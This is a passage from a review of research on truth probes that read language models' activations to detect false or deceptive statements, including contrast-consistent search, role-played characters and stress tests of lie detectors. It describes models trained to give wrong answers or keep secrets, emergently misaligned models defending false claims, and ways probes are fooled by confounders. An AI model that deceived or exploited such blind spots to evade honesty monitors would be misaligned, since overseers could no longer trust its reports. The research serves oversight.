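Most checks on what the assistant says can miss a trained denial, because the same training shaped all of the assistant's answers. Someone who has the network's weights can instead examine the activations it computes while processing a statement. If a linear probe can distinguish true statements from false ones using these activations, the activations contain information about whether the statements are true, whatever the character then says.

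Researchers developed the main methods between 2022 and 2025 on models that are now old and mostly small. The results below are therefore historical, but people still use the methods and debate the objections to them.

### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, started with statements simple enough for the networks to classify, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Each set covered one topic and used one template, and each statement had a true or false label.

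The next step is to choose which activations to read, since every token has its own activations at every layer. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model again with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. If copying activations moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the answer depended on those activations.

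Copying had this effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. The name comes too early to reflect the whole statement, and the last position mostly encodes the word the model is about to output. Marks and Tegmark therefore took the layer 15 activations at the full stop ending the statement. For the probes, they used only the statements, without the examples or the request for a verdict.

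Each statement now has a list of activations and a label. Logistic regression, which Pacchiardi and colleagues used to turn 48 answers into a probability of lying, can also turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true. Fitting chooses one weight per activation to best separate the true statements from the false ones, and the list of weights is the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler direction that needs no fitting. They subtracted the average activations of the false statements from the average activations of the true ones.

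A probe that does well on further statements about cities may be detecting words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", rather than truth. Negated statements reveal this, because "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same pair of words but is false. Marks and Tegmark reported that earlier probes had failed on statements containing "not", and found that adding negated statements to the training set made their own probes work better on other topics.

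The hardest test uses a topic absent from the probe's training data. In the 13-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified the statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The sizes of numbers don't help with the meaning of "fruta", so the probes must have found something the two topics share.

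That shared feature could still be the text's probability. Across the Spanish translations, a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it. In the negated translations the correlation was −0.89, because the model gives the correct translation a high probability even after "does not mean". Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely text with no factual content. On topics where true statements are improbable, this probe did worse than chance at identifying them. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than probability. But all the statements were uncontroversial, so the experiment couldn't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

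The method has changed little since. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from the same collection, read the activations at each statement's last token, and compared layers by holding out one topic at a time. Later tests have given less favorable results for such probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that many partly track other things, such as whether a reply follows instructions.

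*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why a network trained to predict words would develop a truth direction, based on experiments with a tiny one-layer network. In its training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so the accuracy of the earlier text helped to predict what came next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false only much later.

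### Moving the needle

A probe's accuracy shows that a truth direction correlates with whether statements are true, but not that the model uses it. The direction might be a by-product that later layers ignore. To find out, researchers change the activations along that direction and check whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark did this with the Spanish translations. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, scaled so that the probe would now rate an average false statement like an average true one. They then measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" in the model's verdict:

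effect = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before) ÷ (D for true statements − D for false statements before)

An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Suppose D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and the change raises it to 0.4 for the false ones. The effect is then 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements.

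The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 13B.

| Training statements | How the direction was found | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two probes were about equally accurate on the translations, but changing the activations along the second probe's direction affected the output several times as much as changing them along the first. An accurate probe can therefore point in a direction that has little effect on the output. The choice of method made much less difference in the 70-billion-parameter model.

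The direction in the last row also gives reason for caution about the interventions. It came from text with no factual content, and the probe built on it was poor at judging truth in general, but intervening with the direction still changed the model's verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are nearly always probable text. An intervention shows that the network uses a direction, but researchers need tests on varied topics to find out what the direction represents.

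### Searching without labels

The truth probes described so far all need labels from people. This limits them to statements that people can check, and they may find what people believe instead of what the network has encoded. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They reasoned that few other features of a text have this property, so searching the activations for a direction that has it should find the truth.

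Their method, called *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into a pair of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The network processes both. The two sets of activations differ in an uninteresting way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives p(yes) and p(no), the probabilities that the first and second texts are true. An algorithm adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

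consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes that solution. The total loss is 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for one that gives 0.9 and 0.2, and zero for one that gives 1 and 0.

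Neither penalty depends on the right answer, so a probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets them all right. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe's output scored better, which requires a little outside knowledge of the answers.

Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy on five models. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with questions that had been answered wrongly, to see if the models would continue the pattern. This had little effect on most models' answers. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a network's activations can still contain information about the right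 answer when its output becomes less accurate.

### Finding Alice's opinion instead

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the two penalties perfectly. This contradicts the argument for the method, which depends on truth being unusual in satisfying them.

A probe can reach zero loss by detecting only whether a question mentions an animal. For "Are cats mammals?", such a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", which mentions no animal, it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the total loss is zero. A second theorem shows how to turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss, under a slightly corrected version of the penalties.

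These proofs show that a low loss is no reason to believe that the probe has found the truth. They don't show that the search will find the probes they describe, because a linear probe may be unable to represent the property, and the algorithm may converge on another solution. The result depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, and that has to be determined by experiment.

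Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of them perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

No real collection of reviews looks like that, so the next experiment added a character, Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. For each review, the researchers picked her opinion at random and stated it in the prompt. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their output depended little on the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt stated her opinion several times.

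A third experiment involved classifying short texts by topic. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never gave her opinion on the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Two other methods that use no labels stayed accurate, although the activations visibly formed groups that matched Alice's behaviour as well as the topic.

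Probes trained with labels worked well in all these cases, so the correct answer was still readable, but searching without labels found a different direction.

The experiments are weaker evidence that the network represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment might only have detected whether the "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the word in Alice's opinion. Their broader argument doesn't depend on what the probe detected. A network can better predict text from many kinds of people if it represents what each of them believes. A flat-earther's beliefs are also consistent under negation, so any method that looks for a consistent set of answers could find the flat-earther's instead of the network's.

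Later researchers kept the contrast pairs but became more doubtful about contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the same weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Marks and Tegmark used contrast-consistent search only as one of three methods for comparison, and most of the newer probes in this report depend on labels.

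### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Training a probe on labeled data brings back the difficulty of separating what a model knows from what its characters say. A probe trained on a truthful assistant's answers could have learned to detect the truth or to predict what the model is about to say. The probe's results would differ between these two cases only when the model says something false.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models in which a character's answer can differ from what the model knows. The models learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake if the name was "Bob". In the arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 25 + 31 = 66. When judging a review, he calls it positive if it contains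 any word from a list of positive words. The researchers trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. On the questions where the two disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe's output entirely matches the correct answers, and 0 means that it entirely matches Bob's. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer. Probes on later layers were unpredictable and sometimes matched Bob's answers, presumably because those layers prepare the output. They therefore recommend the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well on the training task as the best layer's probe.

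To summarise how much of the truth a probe recovers, they used

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones, to imitate a situation in which people can check only easy questions. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

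In the arithmetic task, the model can work out Bob's wrong sum from the right one, which may make the right answer easier to recover. Bob's method of judging reviews doesn't require a correct judgement first, and the same probe still recovered 92% there. The setup also favours the probe because the same model has to answer correctly for Alice, which makes it useful to work out the right answer before the name takes effect. A model that always denies a fact might never retrieve it, as may have happened in Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models.

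When trained on Alice's easy questions, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. This fell to 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, even though being able to do so without labels was supposed to be the method's advantage. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, it recovered none of the gap when the wording of the questions varied, while the best labelled probe still recovered 83%.

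Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without deciding which answers were right. They recorded how the probe's score changed from layer to layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on each new question departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method worked less well on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it was responding to the change in behaviour and not only to his name. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers could use this method to decide which of a model's answers to investigate.

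### What Noor believes is in the pitcher

Bob answers by a rule that training attached to his name, but many characters are wrong only because they missed something. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) searched the activations of Mistral 7B for both the facts of a story and a character's view of them.

In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and labeled whether Noor would agree and whether an all-knowing observer, whom they call the *oracle*, would agree. The two labels differ only when Noor misses the swap, so a probe trained without such stories couldn't have told the two viewpoints apart.

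The researchers trained a separate probe on each *attention head*, one of the parallel units that carry information between tokens. Probes on many heads could identify the oracle's view. Most probes did no better than chance at identifying Noor's, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both views, so a single probe could detect from their activations whether Noor was right or mistaken.

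Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction for "Noor thinks so, but it is false". They asked the model what Noor believes and counted its correct answers for stories where she missed the swap, its correct answers for stories where she saw it, and the pairs for which it answered both versions correctly.

| Model | Missed the swap | Saw the swap | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
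| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, shifted | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, unchanged | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, shifted | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Random shifts of the same kind had almost no effect. The last column is the most informative, because a model can do well on the first by answering more often that Noor is mistaken. That seems to be most of what happened in DeepSeek, where the share of pairs with both versions right barely changed. In Mistral that share nearly doubled, which is better evidence that the direction helps the model track what Noor knows. The same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of mistaken characters, from 30% to 40%.

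Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle's view as the model's own belief, which is generous because the label records only the story's facts. Like Zhang's scenes, these stories put all the facts in the prompt, so the probes don't show what knowledge is stored in the weights. The probe results do support Farquhar and colleagues' guess that a network represents other people's beliefs in a form that a probe can find. More recent work on how networks track characters' beliefs, including *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), cites the study.

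### Ranking answers the network never gives

A truth probe can correctly label "BMW makes the Volvo B58" as false even if the network doesn't know who makes it, because the activations might only reflect uncertainty about the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore use K, the share of pairs in which a correct answer outscores a wrong one. K also doesn't depend on which answer the network happens to give. For the B58 question, their probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. When K is 1, the network counts as knowing the fact perfectly under that scoring method. It has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average K, over many facts, than any score based on its output probabilities.

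Gekhman and colleagues tested three scores of the second kind, since no one can test every possible one. Two used the probability that the model would produce the answer, with and without a correction for the answer's length. The third, which did best every time, was the probability that the model would call an answer true when shown it. In Llama this score came fairly close to the probe, which is why Llama has the smallest gap. Much of the knowledge that looks hidden when a model has to produce an answer is therefore available when it only has to check one.

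The researchers trained the probe on roughly 2,000 questions about other facts, so it couldn't have learned the test answers. They mostly used questions the model could answer, taking its usual reply as the correct example and one of its wrong replies as the incorrect one. If the model doesn't know an answer, a probe can't learn the difference between right and wrong from the model's activations.

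For 56% of the roughly 1,700 test questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and the researchers added the correct one by hand. The probe ranked that answer first in the 9% of questions mentioned earlier. In 7.2% of questions, the probe also ranked every pair correctly and the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%. The researchers compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

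In these cases, the correct answer was also the only candidate the model hadn't written. A probe that favoured unfamiliar candidates would produce some of the same results, so anyone repeating the experiment should add wrong answers from the same database and check that the probe ranks them low.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and the probe's choices 23.7%. When the candidates always included the correct answer, the probe was right 32.0% of the time. A perfect judge would have scored 44.3% on the samples alone, so the models often produced a correct answer that the probe didn't choose. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since there were a thousand attempts. Sampling can therefore overstate what a network knows on some questions and understate it on others.

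### Information that nothing uses

Whether the network knows "Volvo Buses" depends on how much it matters that the network uses the information. The argument against counting it as knowledge is that a classifier can extract information the network doesn't use. For example, the activations for the number 7,919 contain enough information to establish that it is prime, and a powerful enough classifier could do the arithmetic itself. Researchers use linear probes partly for this reason, because a probe that only computes a weighted sum of the activations can do little of the computation itself.

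A linear probe's success can be partly luck. Mallen and colleagues tried ten million random directions and found that directions that separate right from wrong answers reasonably well are fairly common. A moderate AUROC therefore means little until someone compares it with the AUROCs of random directions.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions add to the doubt, because changing activations along the directions found by two equally accurate probes had very different effects on the output. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, a direction that the network does not use is not a belief, however well it matches the truth. It would also be odd to call a character a liar because of information that played no part in producing its words.

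But people often know things they aren't using. A woman who can't recall an actor's name but recognises it at once surely knew it. Similarly, when a quirky model answers for Bob, the correct answer has little influence on its output, but changing one name in the prompt makes the model use that answer without any change to its weights. Training can also make a model use information that it previously didn't, as post-training apparently did with the signal for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

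The bus is a harder case than Bob. When asked to check the candidates, the model rated "Volvo Buses" no higher than "BMW Group", so it did not use the difference the probe found either to produce an answer or to check one. That difference is encoded knowledge in the modest sense used here, because the probe can read it from the activations. Calling it a belief would require further evidence, such as a finding that shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes which company the model names.

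If an auditor is worried that a network contains instructions for making a weapon, readable information in its activations is a reason for concern even if no current character uses it, because a different prompt or a little more training might lead a character to reveal it. To decide whether the assistant's denial was dishonest, the auditor also needs evidence that the information was active when the assistant spoke and affected what it said.

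## Whether truth probes follow the character or the network

Most truth probes are trained on plain statements with no particular speaker, but an auditor usually wants to examine a network while it is playing a character. Suppose the network is playing Darwin and processes the sentence "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which physicists accepted in 1882 and reject today. A probe that follows the network should score the sentence as false, while one that follows the character should score it as true. The second probe can't reveal that the network has stored something Darwin would deny.

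Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether truth probes follow the character or the network. One found that probe scores barely moved when a network simulated a historical character, and another found that they reversed during a conversation. The third found that the answer depends on how researchers trained the probe.

### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues created 15 characters, ten based on real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five based on types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the claims are false today, a probe that detects only truth should score both groups alike. Before the network took on any character, the two groups' average scores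 were nearly the same.

The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, written in the first person, appeared in the context without naming the character.
- *Character fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 replies that another model had written in character.
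- *Open Character Training* began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this description over its own ordinary replies, then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

With either the system prompt or the character fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and similar details in character at least 98% of the time. With 32 biographical questions in the context, it did so about half the time.

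The researchers scored each claim by placing it in the user's turn, on a scale where 0 was the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. After character fine-tuning, the claims the character believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. Claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

The model's behaviour also suggested weak commitment to these false claims. The researchers had the model state one in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims from the character's period. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

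The character still had a measurable effect on the probe, which the researchers call the *protection gap*:

protection gap = change in score of claims the character believed − change in score of claims the character rejected

Taking on a character generally lowered the scores of both groups, but the believed claims fell less than the rejected ones. The gap is the difference between the two drops, so if the believed claims fall by 1 and the rejected ones by 2, the gap is +1. At layer 56 the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 after character fine-tuning, 0.46 with biographical questions and 0.56 after Open Character Training. These are differences in raw probe scores, not positions on the scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.93 does not mean that the claims moved almost all the way from false to true.

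Part of the gap depends little on which character is simulated. In a test at layer 30 of Llama, questions about a character's own biography produced a gap of 0.88, questions about the other characters produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about 0.33. Much of the effect in Llama may therefore come from putting any historical biography in the context. In the smaller Qwen3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

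The researchers also trained a probe that told the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. A network can apparently encode what is true separately from what a character would accept, as Mistral 7B did with Noor's beliefs about the milk. But a language model wrote the two groups of claims from different instructions, so the probe may have partly learned a difference in style.

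### When training goes deeper

Open Character Training produced much more committed characters. Llama defended 62.3% of the false claims its character believed, but only 13.5% of those the character rejected. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

The size of the accompanying shift in the activations depends on how the researchers measured it. They calculated the protection gap on the scale from 0 to 1:

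| Probe and scale | Layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and scale refitted to the trained model | 30 | 0.124 |
| Probe and scale refitted to the trained model | 56 | 0.201 |
| Original model's probe and scale | 56 | 0.04 |
| Original model's probe, with 0 and 1 reset for the trained model | 56 | 0.39 |

All the results are positive, so the training probably moved the believed claims towards the true end of the scale. But results at a single layer range from 0.04 to 0.39, so the size of the shift is unclear. The layer 30 figure deserves less weight, because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at that layer when tested on ordinary true and false statements in chat format. At layer 56, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.92.

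A larger shift came from training that wasn't meant to create a character. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from none. False claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28 on the scale from 0 to 1. The model defended 56% of false claims when challenged and relied on 82% of them in later reasoning.

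The 0.28 probe figure covers only the two categories about atrocities, while the 56% defence rate covers 390 claims in 13 categories, including simple facts whose probe scores rose by just 0.01. The model often defended falsehoods in every category, whether or not their scores had moved, so its defence of a particular falsehood is poor evidence that the network had come to represent that falsehood as true. It defended true claims less often, however, at a rate of only 35%.

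The emergently misaligned models had also been trained on more examples than the character models, so the researchers trained one model on 7,049 replies in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace and another on as many examples of bad medical advice. Scores for Lovelace's false beliefs rose by 0.17, and the model defended 3.3% of them. Scores for the claims about atrocities rose by 0.44, and the model trained on medical advice defended 45.8% of its false claims. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, although this comparison involved only one historical character.

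### Opposite day

The results for system prompts suggest that a truth probe mostly ignores a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where it doesn't. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and added "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer. A probe then scored each answer from the activations at that word. For a set of questions, they calculated

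margin = sum of (probe's score for the right answer − its score for the wrong answer)

If the probe scores the right answer at 2 and the wrong one at −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores the wrong answers as truer.

In the simplest test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked the model to reverse its answers. Two questions with reversed answers followed. On general facts, the model's accuracy then fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. The probe had been trained only on ordinary questions, so it may have detected the expected answer instead of the true one.

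The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. The labels marked the true answers in both cases, so the probe could no longer succeed by detecting the expected answer.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The sturdier probe still separated right from wrong answers on general facts, but its scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

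The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy was still 95.0% on general facts but had fallen from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. After the other conversation, accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The chakra result is easier to interpret because the consciousness questions include whether the model has subjective experiences, and not everyone would accept the researchers' answer key.

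The results were similar whether Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation or was given replayed text. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. When the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the scores moved partway back towards the right answers.

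Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After the model had supposedly written a tale about a civilisation inside the Sun, the scores for questions about it hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. So putting a false claim in the context is not enough to reverse the probe. It seems to matter that the model has played a speaker who makes the claim without presenting it as fiction.

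Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play rather than to a change in the model's knowledge. This explanation fits both the rapid changes during the argument and the fact that the weights stay the same throughout a conversation. But the researchers tested only a few conversations and didn't identify the mechanism. They also read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't show that these activations caused the model to choose it.

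The effect of changing a model's activations can also depend on the conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The researchers found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" when they added it to the activations just before an answer. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made the model more likely to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its original effect.

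Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, was even less reliable. After a long conversation, the probes it found often ranked wrong answers above right ones even on general facts.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested three probing methods on four models and found that irrelevant text in the context could still noticeably change the score a probe gave a sentence. Probes trained on isolated statements can therefore be unreliable even when the model isn't playing a character.

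### True and false answers from the same character

Von Klinski and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once as one of 15 characters who contradict established facts. Five characters are types found today, such as a conspiracy theorist; five are historical, such as a phrenologist who can supposedly spot a liar by the shape of his skull; and five come from fictional worlds, such as a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

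The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so a false answer given in character contradicts the model's default belief. They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Most of the probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

But the probe could have achieved these scores by detecting the prompt. Every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", while every true one followed "You are a helpful assistant". The researchers therefore put both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. In one version the conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was real, and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood. Since the prompt no longer reveals the label, the probe has to rely on a difference between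 the answers.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same true statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| "Did you lie?" asked after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |
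| The researchers' new training examples | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The training data explain much of this pattern. The probe in the first row learned from statements that were all true, and only the instructions before them differed. It could learn to recognise an instruction to be dishonest without learning to recognise a false statement. The prompts for the probe in the fourth row were identical, so it had to learn from differences between the replies, and its score barely changed.

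Inserting an answer after a character's prompt makes the network process text it wouldn't normally have written there, but a control test shows that this alone can't explain the probes' failures. When the researchers inserted both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 after a character's prompt.

That probe comes from Cooney and colleagues, and its low score may partly reflect their definition of lying, which depends on what the model believes in that context. A sincere conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was staged isn't lying, but would be lying if he said it was real. A lie detector that followed the character would therefore rank these answers in the opposite order from one that followed the assistant's default belief. This can't be the full explanation, because the probe did well with separate prompts,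 where it treated the characters' ordinary false answers as lies.

### What a probe can mistake for truth

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for *confounders*, properties that usually accompany truth in a probe's training data and that the probe may detect instead of truth. They built three tests in which only the false answer has the suspected property.

*Likelihood* is the probability the network assigns to an answer. In the original collection, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 83.1% of pairs. For the test, the researchers filled the context with a quiz that awarded a point for each false answer, including many rounds in which the model had given the false answer and scored. The false answer to the next question was then always more probable than the true one.

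*Persona belief* is what the character privately thinks. In one example, the model plays Nora, who believes 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither 42 nor 13 breaks an instruction.

*Compliance* means following instructions. The prompt is to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer is written as "(13)", which breaks the instruction about brackets, and the false answer is written as "[11]", which follows it.

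Some earlier probes passed the likelihood and persona-belief tests in Llama, but nearly all failed the compliance test, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956, but this isn't reassuring because it had ranked most answers the wrong way round when the characters and the assistant had separate prompts. In ordinary training data, a true reply usually also does what the user asked, so a probe can easily learn to detect compliance instead of truth.

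These tests explain only part of the failure under character prompts. The probe trained on replies to identical prompts had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, yet it was the best of the earlier probes when true and false answers shared a character prompt. Conversely, the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 on the characters. Brackets may be a poor stand-in for obeying a role, and the researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain.

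A simpler experiment shows how a truth probe can turn upside down without the network losing the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which the prompt states a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model must tell an ally the value and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may detect either. With rivals they are always opposite, so

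AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the required answer = 1

On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the model was supposed to give. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true value, so the truth was still readable from the activations. The first probe's low score reflected what it had learned to detect.

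The experiment is more favourable to probes than most real audits are. The prompt states the secret, so the second probe may only have found a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many examples as the first, including correctly labelled deceptive ones, which an auditor seldom has. Still, a score far below chance is not evidence that the network has stopped representing the truth.

### The new probe and its limits

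Von Klinski and colleagues designed their own probe to avoid the confounders they had found. They trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, some of them negated. They added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labeled "Yes" as true even though "No" follows the instruction and is more probable.

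The probe reads the activations at the token that ends the assistant's turn. Moving an earlier truth probe from the last token of the statement to this position raised its AUROC under character prompts from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the training statements in chat format brought no further gain (0.885), but then adding the questions with wrong-answer instructions to the training data raised the score to 0.975.

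The new probe also scored nearly perfectly on the three confounder tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe's training examples separate truth from likelihood and obedience in much the same way as the tests do. Its success with the 15 characters is more convincing, because its training examples included no conspiracy theorists or phrenologists.

The probe was weakest on fictional characters. On answers given under the same character prompt, its AUROC for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books was 0.892 in Llama but only 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that networks learn so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real one. A wizard who calls a winged horse a living animal is also correct about his own world, whereas a phrenologist is wrong about the real world.

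The new probe wasn't the best in every model either. In Gemma 3, it averaged 0.900 under character prompts, while the probe trained on replies to identical prompts averaged 0.934. Every conversation was one question and one short answer, so the results don't show whether the new probe would still work in the conversation about chakras. To judge a single answer, an auditor also needs a cut-off score, which an AUROC doesn't provide, and the right cut-off may change with the character.

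### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three studies put the network into character differently, tested different statements and used probes with different training data.

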